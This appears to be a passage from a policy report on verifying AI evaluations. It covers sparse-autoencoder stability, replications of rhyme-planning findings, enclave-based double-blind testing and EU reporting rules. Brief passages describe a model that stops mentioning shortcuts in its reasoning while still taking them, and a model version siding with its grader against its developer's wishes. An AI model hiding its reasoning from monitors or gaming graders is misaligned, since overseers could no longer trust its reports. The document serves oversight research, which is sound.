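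The evidence required should depend on the claim. A developer that uses a feature as a monitor needs to show that the monitor works on new data. A developer that claims a feature is part of the model's reasoning, or that a feature is absent, also needs evidence from other seeds.

### What a standard could require

For a safety claim that rests on a particular feature, a standard could ask the developer to:

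- publish or deposit the autoencoder's weights, training data, code and seed, so that others can regenerate the feature
- train several more autoencoders with different seeds, and report the feature's reappearance rate and the matching rule
- remove the matching features in the other runs and report whether the model's behaviour changes in the same way
- check whether the feature mainly reflects one dominant direction in the activations

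More runs give a more precise estimate of how often a feature reappears. A feature that appears in three of five other runs has a rate of 0.6, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.23 to 0.88. If it appears in 57 of 95, the rate is the same, but the interval narrows to between 0.50 and 0.69. Five extra runs can therefore separate a feature that nearly always appears from one that almost never does, but they can't support much finer distinctions.

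Even five extra runs could take a lot of compute for a large model. A first step that needs less compute might be to screen features using statistics from a single run. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), six such statistics ranked a stable feature above an unstable one about 87% of the time. After screening, the developer could reserve the extra runs for the claims that matter most.

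For circuits, Méloux and colleagues recommend resampling the prompts at least 100 times and reporting the average overlap. They tentatively suggest a minimum of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable, well above the 0.56 they measured. A standard could also require tests with reworded prompts, since a circuit that passes on one sentence pattern may fail on another.

Mahale proposes that the developer list every combination of settings that a competent analyst could defend, run them all, and report how many support the most common conclusion. A regulator that tolerates 20% disagreement would accept the conclusion only if at least 80% of the analyses agreed. In Mahale's own test, 41% of the analyses supported the most common conclusion. Under this rule, the regulator doesn't have to decide which settings are correct, but a developer could still pass by listing only settings that agree, so someone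 independent should review the list.

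## Repeating Anthropic's rhyme-planning result on open models

Anyone can train a new autoencoder on GPT-2 because OpenAI released the model's weights. If a finding is about a company's private model, outsiders can only try the experiment on a different one. In 2025, for example, Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from October 2024, chooses a rhyming word before writing the line that ends with it. Five teams have since looked for the same behaviour in open models, and their results differ.

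### The carrot and the rabbit

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Claude continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The team had expected Claude to improvise, writing word by word and looking for a rhyme only at the end, rather than plan by choosing a rhyme such as "rabbit" first and writing towards it.

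To find out, they used a cross-layer transcoder, a second network trained to imitate a model's MLP layers (the parts that process each token separately) using features like those of a sparse autoencoder. Each feature takes its input from one layer and can add to the output of that layer and all later ones, so researchers can trace how features influence each other and the next word.

Working back from "rabbit", the team found features for both "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. The "rabbit" features also promoted the word "like", as if Claude were setting up a comparison. The team then suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and injected a "green" feature, one token position at a time. The final word changed only when they intervened at the line break.

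Anthropic's researchers also injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and Claude ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. Since 70% of 25 isn't a whole number, they probably counted each word separately, which would make the result 35 of 50. They found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they investigated. Either the transcoder missed some features or Claude doesn't always plan.

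### What outsiders lacked

Nobody outside Anthropic could repeat this experiment, because they did not have:

- Claude's weights
- the transcoder, which had 30 million features
- the steering strength, the number that sets how hard the researchers pushed on each feature

Anthropic shared much of the method. A companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), gives guidance on building a cross-layer transcoder, details of how the diagrams were simplified, and code for displaying them. Participants in an Anthropic fellowship programme then released a free library that does similar tracing on open models. In a joint review by five organisations, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and others report that such re-implementations have reproduced many of the original findings about how models work.

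Outsiders could therefore apply the method to another model. But Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, conclude that outsiders cannot reproduce the rhyme result itself because the model is private and the method is complex.

### Seven combinations of model and transcoder

In September 2026, Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tested the result on four open models with six open transcoders, using one consumer graphics card. The models had 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, and Jacopin estimates that Claude 3.5 Haiku is 100 to 1,000 times larger. The paper splits the original finding into three claims:

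1. The intervention works at only one position.
2. That position is the line break.
3. Features for the planned word are active there before the model writes the line.

Only the second and third claims are evidence of planning. The first could also be true of a model that improvises, since intervening just before the rhyme would change the rhyme in that model too.

Anthropic's team found features by tracing back from a finished word. No tool could do this for these transcoders on consumer hardware, so Jacopin instead searched for features that push the model towards words with a given rhyme. This method finds features that help produce a word, but could miss features involved only in planning it.

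One test poem ended "She wandered in the dark about, And found a hidden passage", and the model had to supply the last word. Jacopin suppressed features for words like "about", injected one for "around", and repeated this at every token and at eight strengths. The table shows the best result for each combination:

| Model | Transcoder features | Poem's rhyme | Best strength | Chance of injected word before, per million | Chance after, per million |
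|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 426,000 | -out | 25 | 0.05 | 482,000 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 524,000 | -ee | 25 | 1.1 | 853,000 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 16,000 per layer | -ation | 25 | 0.27 | 9,100 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20,000 per layer | -teen | 1 | 0.03 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 20,000 per layer | -teen | 5 | 0.11 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20,000 per layer | -ation | 10 | 0.27 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 20,000 per layer | -ation | 2.5 | 0.21 | 0.8 |

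In all seven combinations, steering had an effect at only one position, as in the original. But in six of them that position was the last token of the prompt, right before the rhyme word, and in the seventh it was one token earlier. Steering at the line breaks did nothing. Only the first two combinations made the injected word likely enough to change what the model wrote.

### Controls

Jacopin repeated the test with random features in place of the chosen one. Most of these also had their largest effect at the last token, where they made the words they normally promote more likely. Almost any intervention has its largest effect just before the next word, so a peak at that position is little evidence of planning. The size of the effect is better evidence. In Gemma and Llama, the chosen features were more than 100 times as strong as the best random ones, but in the strongest Qwen3 combination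 they were only four times as strong.

A second check covered every feature active at the line breaks, including those the original search had missed. Features pointing to the coming rhyme were no more common there than in the middle of a line.

The first tests also gave the models little to plan, because only one word was missing. So Jacopin ended the prompt at the line break, applied the steering there, and had the models write the whole last line. They wrote 8,640 lines in all. With "around" injected, Gemma began 703 of 720 lines with that word. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", which keeps the poem's original rhyme.

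On Gemma, 38 of 720 steered lines ended in the injected rhyme, compared with 21 unsteered ones, but some of the steered lines had repeated the injected word, "around", at the end. When Jacopin excluded every line that contained the injected word, the count was 0 with steering and 17 without. Jacopin chose this way of counting after seeing the data, but none of the six ways of counting in the paper gives evidence of a plan at the line break.

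Activation patching uses no features, whereas the other tests all depend on having the right ones. Jacopin took two poems that were identical except for the last word of the third line, which set a different rhyme. While Gemma processed one poem, Jacopin replaced its activity at the line break, in every layer, with its activity from the other poem. If the line break held a plan, the rhyme should have changed. It moved to the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, against 4 without patching, a gap that could easily be chance. The test was large enough to detect a shift in about 1.4% of lines. Jacopin could run it only on Gemma, because Llama rarely rhymed on these poems.

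Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) had reached a similar conclusion with different tools in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*. They gave the carrot line to the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B, which replied "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." Features for "habit" affected the output only at the last step.

### Choices that changed the answer

The original paper doesn't give a steering strength, so Jacopin had to try several, and the best one ranged from 1 to 25. The choice of feature mattered even more. In one Qwen3 combination, injecting a different feature for the same purpose raised the largest effect from 3.5 to 33,860 times the starting probability, so a team that tried only the first feature would have missed almost all of the effect.

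Even a published steering multiplier may not carry over to another model. Maar and colleagues used 1.5 throughout, but Jacopin found that the quantity being multiplied was about 4 in one Llama model and 116 in Gemma 2 2B, so the same multiplier produced very different steering strengths.

Coding mistakes can also look like findings. An earlier paper, *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026), presented the single-position effect as a replication of Anthropic's planning site. According to a July 2026 correction, only the first of the three claims held up. The code had also read the model's activity from the wrong point within each layer, so it reported rhyme features as active when their true value was zero. The steering results didn't depend on that code. Jacopin found the error by checking whether the transcoder could reconstruct the model's own output, a check that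 an artifact contract could require.

### Rhyme planning in larger Qwen3 models

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) reports a kind of rhyme planning. Ameisen works at Anthropic and co-wrote its original paper, so this isn't a fully independent check, but the models, transcoders and code are public. Hanna and Ameisen used a separate transcoder for each layer, although Jacopin describes the transcoders as cross-layer.

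In forward planning, an early representation causes a later word; in backward planning, it also shapes the words leading up to that word. A simple example of backward planning is completing "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to write "an" before "accountant". Models with fewer than 14 billion parameters often wrote "a" instead. In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" were active before the article and helped the model choose "an".

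For couplets, Hanna and Ameisen multiplied the features for the rhyme sound at the end of the first line by −3 and the features for another sound by 7. About 40% of couplets from the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models then had the new rhyme. That 40% is a substantial effect, since the 14-billion-parameter model rhymes only about 60% of the time without steering.

But they found little backward planning. When they removed the last word of a line written under steering, the steered model was no more likely to supply the new rhyme than when it completed the original line. The earlier words in the line didn't lead up to the new rhyme, whereas in Anthropic's example "like a starving" leads up to "rabbit". They conclude that planning increases with scale but that even the large models they tested seldom plan far ahead.

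This is compatible with Jacopin's result because the effects appeared mainly in models several times larger than any Jacopin tested. On the two sizes both papers covered, 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, Hanna and Ameisen found that steering changed the line no more than ordinary random sampling did. Another reason is that they used features for sounds, while Jacopin used features for whole words.

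The papers also differ over what counts as planning. Even a model that improvises needs information from the end of the first line to produce a rhyme, so changing the rhyme's sound there may work much like changing the word itself. An effect at the line break is better evidence of planning, because it suggests that the model has computed something about the next line and stored it separately from the word it must rhyme with.

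### Patching models of up to 70 billion parameters

Patching the line break in larger models would show whether Jacopin's result was due to small models, and it needs no transcoder. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, had already done this in May 2026 on 14 open models. For each model they used five pairs of poems and generated 100 lines per position. Some of the results were:

| Model | Rhymes moved by patching the last word of line one | Rhymes moved by patching the line break |
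|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma 3 27B relied on the line break. Ma and Rui traced most of the effect to five attention heads that copy information from the rhyme word to the line break. The sample was only five pairs of poems, and the effect varied a lot between them, but neither the sample size nor the variation can explain such a large gap between this model and the others.

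Maar and colleagues found the same exception by another method. They steered 23 open models using the average difference in activity between lines with one rhyme and lines with another. Steering at the last word worked in every model, but steering at the line break had a clear effect only in Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 2 9B.

Llama 3.1 70B is much larger but showed almost no effect at the line break, so scale alone doesn't explain where the rhyme is stored. Gemma's tokenizer can't be the whole reason either, because the smaller Gemma 3 models split text the same way. The Qwen3 results support both Hanna and Ameisen's finding that the end of the first line controls the rhyme and Jacopin's finding that the line break doesn't.

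It is less settled whether models build the second line to reach the rhyme. Maar and colleagues deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had each model fill in that word. All the models, including Qwen3, supplied the right rhyme more often than chance, so the remaining words led towards it. However, Hanna and Ameisen's test on Qwen3 found little sign of this. To resolve the disagreement, a team could patch the last word of the first line and the line break in the same models, using the same poems, and then apply the deletion test to the resulting lines. If those lines lead to the new rhyme even without the first line, the patched position holds a plan in the full sense.

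### What a standard could ask for

Jacopin's public files include the output behind every number in the paper, scripts that rebuild the tables in minutes without a graphics card, and the code for a full rerun. Even a perfect rerun can't confirm or refute Anthropic's claim about Claude, because it uses other models. If a substitute model shows no planning, the cause might be its size, its training, the transcoder or an error in Anthropic's result. If a substitute does plan, as Gemma 3 27B seems to, Anthropic's result becomes more plausible, but Claude might still work differently.

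Anthropic could have narrowed this gap without releasing any weights. A standard for interpretability claims about private models could ask the developer to publish:

- the strength and layers of every intervention, and how the researchers chose them
- the rule for selecting features, with an identifier and example texts for each one used
- the probability of each word before and after steering, at every position, as numbers in a file (Jacopin notes that the original figures are interactive and give no starting probabilities)
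- all 25 poems, every line that Claude wrote for them, and the rule for counting a success
- the same test with random features at the same strength
- hashes of the model and transcoder, and whether a transcoder trained with a new seed finds the same features
- the result of a test that needs no transcoder, such as patching, so that others can run the identical test on their own models

With these records, Jacopin could have used the original strengths and counting rule instead of guessing. Readers could also have checked whether random features had their largest effect at the line break in Claude, as they did at the last token in the small models.

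The records would still have come from Anthropic. Only someone with access to Claude 3.5 Haiku could check the records against the model, try new poems, or find out whether Claude also plans in the half of the poems where the transcoder showed no sign of planning. Patching would be a good first test. Ma and Rui needed only 100 short lines per position, and an outsider could do it without downloading the weights if Anthropic ran the code on its own machines.

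## The double-blind test of a Gemini model in a secure enclave

If Anthropic ran an outsider's patching test on its own machines, the outsider would have to trust Anthropic to use the right model and not to keep the prompts. A secure enclave reduces the need for that trust. In the summer of 2026, two outside organisations used one to test Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a Google model with private weights. They wanted the test to be double-blind, meaning that Google wouldn't see the prompts and the testers wouldn't see the weights.

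The testers were AVERI, a nonprofit that develops methods for auditing AI companies, and Singapore's national AI Safety Institute. AVERI's prompts came from MLCommons, a consortium that makes benchmarks. OpenMined, another nonprofit, provided PySyft, the software that coordinated the two sides. Google DeepMind announced the pilot on 27 August 2026, and *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) explains how it worked. Half of the report's 30 authors list Google as an affiliation, so it is the participants' own account.

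Evaluators usually reach a private model through the developer's servers, where their prompts arrive as readable text. If those prompts end up in later training data, even by accident, the next model may score well because it has seen the questions. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares this to a student who glimpses an exam paper early. Contracts and promises not to keep logs lower the risk, but the evaluator can't easily check that the developer is keeping them. An evaluator with its own copy of the model wouldn't have this problem, but Trask and colleagues know of no outsider that has received a leading model's weights for this purpose.

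### Remote attestation

An enclave encrypts everything in its memory with a key that it creates when it starts and destroys when it stops. But before sending any prompts, the evaluator needs evidence that the distant machine really is an enclave and is running the agreed software. Remote attestation provides this evidence through a chain of trust:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret into each chip. The chip derives a private key from the secret, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key.
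2. As the machine starts, each layer of software hashes the next one before handing over control, from the firmware up to the application.
3. The chip signs the list of hashes, together with a random number that the evaluator has just chosen and a new public key created inside the enclave.
4. The evaluator checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hashes with the ones it expects. If they match, it uses the new key to set up an encrypted connection that only this enclave can read.

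The random number prevents anyone from passing off an old statement as a new one.

To know which hashes to expect, the evaluator needs software with reproducible builds, meaning that anyone can rebuild it from public source code into exactly the same file. The evaluator can then build a copy and calculate the hash, or ask someone it trusts to do so. Without reproducible builds, the evaluator can tell that the software hasn't changed, but not what the software does.

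The software also has to be safe. If the enclave accepted remote logins, an administrator could log in after the check and change the code. The chip's firmware is closed-source, so the evaluator has to trust Intel or AMD for that layer.

### Two parties with secrets

An enclave normally protects one customer from the cloud company. Trask and colleagues use a classic puzzle to explain how it can also protect two customers from each other. Two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. They agree on an open-source program that compares two numbers, outputs which is larger and deletes both. Each millionaire checks that an enclave is running this program, then sends in their own balance.

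This works because both millionaires can read the whole program. In a model test, the developer's code for running the model and the evaluator's code for scoring it may also be secret. OpenMined's software therefore lets each side hide parts of its code. A tool called syft-restrict checks that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. A hidden line could add two arrays of numbers, for example, but couldn't open a network connection.

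The full procedure is:

1. The developer prepares its weights and code, and the evaluator prepares its prompts and code.
2. One of them starts the enclave and pays for it. This party can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers.
3. Both sides request the signed hashes and check them.
4. If necessary, each side uploads a fake version of its material, so that the other can write code that works with it.
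5. Each side uploads its real material and its code, with any secret parts blacked out.
6. Each side reviews the other's code and approves it.
7. The enclave runs the code and sends the results to whichever side the two agreed on in advance.

### The pilot's results

The pilot ran on Google Cloud, on a machine with an Intel processor and one Nvidia H100 graphics processor, both with enclave features. AVERI used prompts that no model had processed before, taken from the reserve set of AILuminate, MLCommons's safety benchmark. The prompts covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. AVERI decrypted the replies, and its staff graded them. The Singapore institute then ran a separate test with its own prompts, written to elicit harmful content relevant to Singapore.

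The technical report gives neither the number of prompts nor any scores. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI gave Google a confidential report with written findings and some small-scale numbers, and nobody published a safety score for Gemini. The pilot is therefore evidence that two organisations can run such a test, but the public cannot learn from it how safely the model behaves. The pilot also used a modest model, which Google described as the fastest and cheapest in its 2.5 family when it became generally available in July 2025.

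An earlier trial, in 2024, used only public material. OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) used GPT-2 in place of a private model and five rows of a biology dataset in place of a secret test. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that agreeing on the computation and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on one call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of this. Beers and Toner (2025) explain in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* that Anthropic could read the institute's evaluation code but not its questions.

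People's time was the main constraint in 2026 too. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review held the pilot back more than computing did. They put the computing overhead below 5%, but this figure comes from Nvidia's tests of the H100, not from the pilot.

### Google's part in the chain of trust

The technical report acknowledges that the pilot fell short of the design in several ways. Rewriting Gemini's code to use only open-source functions would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI knowingly accepted that it couldn't inspect all of the code or check all of it against an approved list. The enclave's operating system is open source, and Google publishes the expected hashes, but outsiders can't rebuild it exactly because each build uses private signing keys. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation.

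An enclave's protection normally depends on the cloud company and the chip maker not working together against the customer. In this pilot, the cloud company had also developed the model being tested, and it ran the service that checked the enclave. These roles were more separate in the 2024 trial, because it ran on Microsoft's cloud and relied on Microsoft and Nvidia for attestation.

Isaac and colleagues' claim that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts" is too strong for this set-up. A dishonest Google might have hidden something in the uninspected code or tampered with its own attestation service, although there is no sign that it did either. The pilot protects much better against accidents than against dishonesty, and accidents, such as an engineer adding a server log to a training dataset, are a large part of the problem. A government with classified prompts would probably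 want an independent attestation service and code it could inspect in full.

AVERI took no payment for the work. It refuses cash from leading AI companies but accepts credits for using their models, including Google DeepMind's.

### Attestable Audits and the cost of an enclave

The pilot's attestation covered the test, but a customer who uses Gemini afterwards can't tell whether the same model is answering. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, extend the chain to the customer. Their University of Cambridge prototype works in three stages:

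1. If the model is too large, an enclave compresses it and signs a statement linking the hash of the original to the hash of the compressed version.
2. A second enclave runs the audit and signs a statement linking the hashes of the model, audit code and test data to the score. This goes into a public log.
3. When a customer later sends a prompt, the enclave checks that the model's hash matches the one in the log and refuses to run if it doesn't. The customer gets a reply with a signed statement linking it to the audited model.

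Schnabl and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.1 8B on Amazon's enclaves, which had no graphics processor, and sent it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The accuracy in the table is for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge:

| | Enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores | No enclave, graphics processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
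| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |

At these speeds, a test with 200 replies of 500 tokens each would take about 15 hours in the enclave and 8 minutes on the graphics processor. According to the prices in the table, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the graphics processor. The paper's abstract gives a figure of 21.7 times, but that is the ratio for four cores without an enclave. The enclave itself slowed the model by only about 10%, but it doubled the price because it needed a larger machine. The rest of the difference in speed and cost comes from the lack of a graphics processor.

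The lower accuracy comes from compressing the model and giving it less room for text so that it would fit in memory. The signed statement from the first stage proves that the small model came from the large one, but not that the two behave alike, so a developer that audits a compressed model still has to show that the result applies to the full one.

Newer chips sharply reduce the overhead. Interpretability studies can also run in enclaves, though with more overhead than simple tests. Pour Demain, a policy think tank, tried this on Tinfoil's enclave service, using a tool that records and changes a model's activations. Tinfoil (2026) reports an overhead of 33–38%. In principle, an outsider could test Claude for rhyme planning in this way without holding its weights.

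### Other ways to show which model ran

A developer can also hash its model's files and sign the hash. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, maintains a tool for this called model signing. Anyone who downloads the model can check that nobody has changed the files since the developer signed them. Customers of a hosted model can't do this check because they don't have the files.

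A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical proof that a computation gave a certain result, and it doesn't reveal the computation's secret inputs. The developer first publishes a commitment to its weights, which works like a hash. It can then prove that the committed weights turned a given prompt into a given reply, and the customer doesn't have to trust any hardware. These proofs have taken many orders of magnitude more computation than running the model. *AViD Workshop 2026* (FAR.AI, 2026), a summary of a meeting of researchers, reports that the gap has narrowed in the past two years and that real-time proofs for leading models are increasingly plausible in the coming years.

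An auditor who has the weights can instead replay a sample of prompts, but exact comparison is harder because many servers don't use deterministic inference. *DiFR* proposes a statistical check that tolerates small numerical differences. The auditor reruns the prompts with the same seed and measures how far the reported tokens are from the ones a trusted copy of the model would choose. Rounding differences change only an occasional token, while a different model should produce more and larger discrepancies.

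| Tool | What it can show | What the checker needs | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash or signature on the weights (OpenSSF model signing) | These are the files that the developer signed | The files and the developer's public key | Can't show which model a server is running |
| Attested run | A real enclave ran this software on data with these hashes | Trust in the chip maker and the attestation service | Hardware flaws; too little memory for the largest models |
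| Zero-knowledge proof of inference | The committed weights gave this output for this input | The commitment and the proof | Very slow to produce for large models |
| Statistical check (*DiFR*) | The outputs fit the stated model, within numerical noise | A trusted copy of the model, the seed and the outputs | Small changes may look like noise |

### Audrey Tang's proposal

The day after Google's announcement, Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, proposed combining several of these tools. Tang (2026), in *Safety Cases We Can Check — Together!*, points out that "Model 4.5" today and "Model 4.5" tomorrow might be different models. Many operating systems, by contrast, come with a hash for each component, so two people can confirm that they have the same version. The proposal has three steps:

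1. The developer publishes a hash for each version it deploys, as part of the model's name. Anyone with the weights can replay its outputs using deterministic inference.
2. An enclave makes a permanent record of the safety tests behind the developer's release report, including full transcripts, hashes of the inputs and the attestation.
3. The developer places the exact deployed version in escrow, with a schedule for releasing it that is fixed in advance. This might be when public models have overtaken it on every risk that the developer tracks. Anyone can then check the hash and transcripts.

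Until the release, zero-knowledge proofs could show that the committed model produced particular outputs.

Under Tang's scheme, a developer that updates its model needs a new hash for the new weights, and the safety record for the old hash no longer applies. A dishonest developer could update the model silently and keep displaying the old hash, and customers couldn't check it without the weights. They could save some replies with the prompts and seeds, then rerun the prompts after the escrowed model is released. If the new replies didn't match the saved ones on the same kind of hardware and software, customers would have evidence of a switch, though possibly years too late. Attested replies like those in Attestable Audits would reveal the switch immediately. Anthropic has committed to prototyping a similar system, which would tie each output to a particular set of weights.

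The hash also has to cover more than the weights. A developer could change the hidden instructions, the safety filter or the tools and get quite different behaviour from the same weights. Tang asks for a hash of each "deployed snapshot", which could include all of these, but someone would need to define what belongs in it.

The proposal protects less well against selective reporting. Trask and colleagues mention a company that tested 27 private variants of a model on a public leaderboard and published the best result. MINT Research identifies the company as Meta. Attestation would have proved which variant earned the published score, but it wouldn't have revealed the other 26.

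A developer could do the same with repeated runs of a single model. In the earlier example of a 200-item test, scores from reruns had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. If a developer ran a dangerous-capability test with that much variation ten times and published only the lowest score, that score would be about 4 points too low on average. All ten runs could still have valid attestations and complete transcripts.

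To prevent selective reporting, a developer could register each run in a public log before it starts, with the model's hash and a serial number. If the developer ran a test ten times and published one result, readers would see all ten entries and could ask about the other nine. The log would also need to include unfinished runs, because whoever hosts the enclave can switch it off during a run. But the log works only if the developer can't run the same test elsewhere first. Double-blind testing helps prevent that, because a developer that has never seen the prompts can't try them in advance.

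Hardware flaws threaten the second step. Schnabl and colleagues cite several known attacks on enclaves. Some infer secrets from side effects of a computation, and others make two memory addresses point to the same place. FAR.AI adds that enclaves typically give limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks, which matters if the developer owns the building that houses the hardware. If someone extracted a chip's private key, they could sign a statement about a test that never happened. The manufacturer could stop trusting that chip or its software version, but this would also cast doubt on older records.

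Running the test on enclaves from two manufacturers would make a forgery harder, since an attacker would have to break both. It would also make the prompts and weights less safe, because a flaw in either could leak them. Tang's escrow step can't undo a leak, but it is a useful backup for the test record because people could eventually rerun the tests without relying on the original hardware.

Model size is a more immediate problem. FAR.AI judges that current enclaves are generally impractical for the most powerful models, whose weights can take up several terabytes. Trask and colleagues plan to connect many enclaves, but the 2024 team warned that the timing of messages between them could leak information about the model. So Tang's second step can't yet cover the models where it would be most useful.

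### Whether the test measures the right thing

An enclave can accurately record the result of a flawed test. If the airline tasks in τ-bench ran in one, an agent that does nothing would still score 38%, and the result would carry a valid signature.

Secrecy can make such faults harder to find. Outsiders discovered the τ-bench problem because they could read the tasks and scoring code. Fewer people can check private prompts and blacked-out code. In the pilot, AVERI's staff could read the replies and notice a broken prompt, but Google's engineers could not point out any harmless reply that was graded as harmful. An evaluator could reduce this problem by publishing its grading rules and a few sample prompts, and by letting a second evaluator regrade the replies inside the enclave.

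The developer also has to agree to the test. Beers and Toner note that OpenMined's system has let companies approve or refuse each question researchers propose, and suggest that lawmakers may need to require companies to accept some of them. Attestation can't show which tests a developer turned down.

### Why training records matter

Evaluators often read a model's written reasoning to find out whether it cheated or recognised that it was being tested. How much they can learn from it depends on how the developer trained the model. For example, if a developer means to penalise a model for taking shortcuts, but a coding error applies the penalty to its written reasoning too, the model might stop mentioning its shortcuts but keep taking them.

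If an outside evaluator tested that model in an enclave, the attestation would be valid and the transcripts complete, but an evaluator who counted the shortcuts the model admitted to would conclude that it had improved. The evaluator could learn from a record of the training run that the model's reasoning was no longer a reliable guide to its behavior.

A developer can have a similar effect without making any single mistake. MINT Research describes a July 2026 proposal from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, to let outsiders examine training runs. Apollo argues that if a developer repeatedly sees troubling reasoning and responds by training on better-looking examples, the result may be hard to distinguish from penalising the reasoning directly. It therefore wants outside assessors to see intermediate versions of the model, the training data, and a record of how the developer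 responded to each warning sign. Apollo's own tests suggest that intermediate versions can differ a lot. In one scenario about breaking a promise, a late version of an OpenAI model sided with the grader against the developer's wishes 87% of the time, compared with 40% for an earlier version.

Verifying a training record is harder than verifying a test, since repeating a whole training run costs too much and may give different weights. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to check random segments of the run instead. The researcher first posts a full description of the planned run to a public ledger. During training, they save the model at regular intervals and post a hash covering each batch of saved copies. A verifier then picks some short segments at random, reruns each from its saved starting point, and compares the result with the saved endpoint, allowing for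 rounding differences.

If a share s of the segments is fabricated and the verifier checks k of them, the chance of catching at least one is at least

1 − (1 − s)^k

If 10% of segments are fabricated, checking 20 segments gives an 88% chance of catching the fraud, and checking 44 gives a 99% chance. If only 1% are fabricated, checking 44 gives a 36% chance. The researcher must not know which segments the verifier will choose until after posting the hashes for the whole run. Nguyen and colleagues also tried to detect fabricated runs from their statistics alone, but couldn't distinguish them from honest runs when the forger had copied genuine statistics.

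The tests used networks with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters, thousands of times smaller than a small language model. Verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much compute as retraining the network, mostly because the verifier also trained a reference copy. A company wouldn't use that much compute to verify a leading model, though rerunning a few segments without the reference copy would take much less.

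Even at full scale, this method would catch an accidental penalty only if the penalty was missing from the posted description. If the description included the faulty code, each rerun segment would apply the same penalty and match the saved result. As with Duke's formula for combining drugs, someone would have to read the code and notice the error.

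## What the EU code and evaluators' guidance ask to be recorded

Google and AVERI decided what to record in the enclave pilot and what to publish. Developers that sell the most advanced models in the European Union have less freedom, because the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, requires them to evaluate their models for "systemic" risks, such as helping people make biological weapons or carry out large cyberattacks. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to comply, and its chapter on safety and security covers testing.

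The code is voluntary, but the obligations behind it are binding, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them since August 2026. A company that doesn't sign has to show compliance in some other way. Under the code's own terms, even a signatory's adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

The European Commission describes the chapter as relevant only to the small number of companies that provide the most advanced models. The experts who chaired the drafting assumed there would be 5 to 15 such companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the text. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The chairs warned that hundreds of models could pass that threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to keep the duties focused on the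 most capable ones.

### Validity and reproducibility in the code

Appendix 3 of the chapter requires evaluations to have three qualities. The glossary defines each one and gives examples of how a company might demonstrate it:

| Quality | Meaning | Examples of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Internal validity | The result is accurate for the test setting and free of faults in method | enough test items; statistical tests; reruns under different conditions; reading transcripts; keeping test questions out of the training data |
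| External validity | The result is a fair guide to how the model behaves outside the test | a record of how the test environment differs from real use |
| Reproducibility | Other people can get a consistent result in the same way | a rerun by an independent party; giving the data, code and set-up to the AI Office, the EU's regulator for these models; using public tools |

The glossary defines reproducibility as the ability to get "consistent model evaluation results using the same input data", with the same techniques, code and conditions. This closely follows the National Academies' definition of reproducibility, as distinct from replication. Checks on whether a finding holds after a change, such as varying the prompts or the environment, come under internal validity.

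The examples of reproducibility differ greatly in strength, and the glossary joins them with "and/or". A company that runs its test once, using Inspect and the same public interface as its customers, could argue that it used publicly available tools, which is one of the examples. But a second laboratory couldn't repeat the test without the prompts, settings and exact model version. A successful rerun by an independent party would be much better evidence, and the AI Office will have to decide how much weight to give each kind.

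A company has to meet these standards in the full risk assessment it carries out before putting a model on the market, and again when something undermines that assessment. During development it can use "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as quick automated ones, that don't have to follow Appendix 3.

### What the AI Office receives

The main record is the Model Report, which a signatory sends to the AI Office. It must include every evaluation result relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks, and describe the tasks, the scoring and what the signatory did to draw out the model's full abilities. It must also contain the system prompt (the standing instructions) and describe each version on the market.

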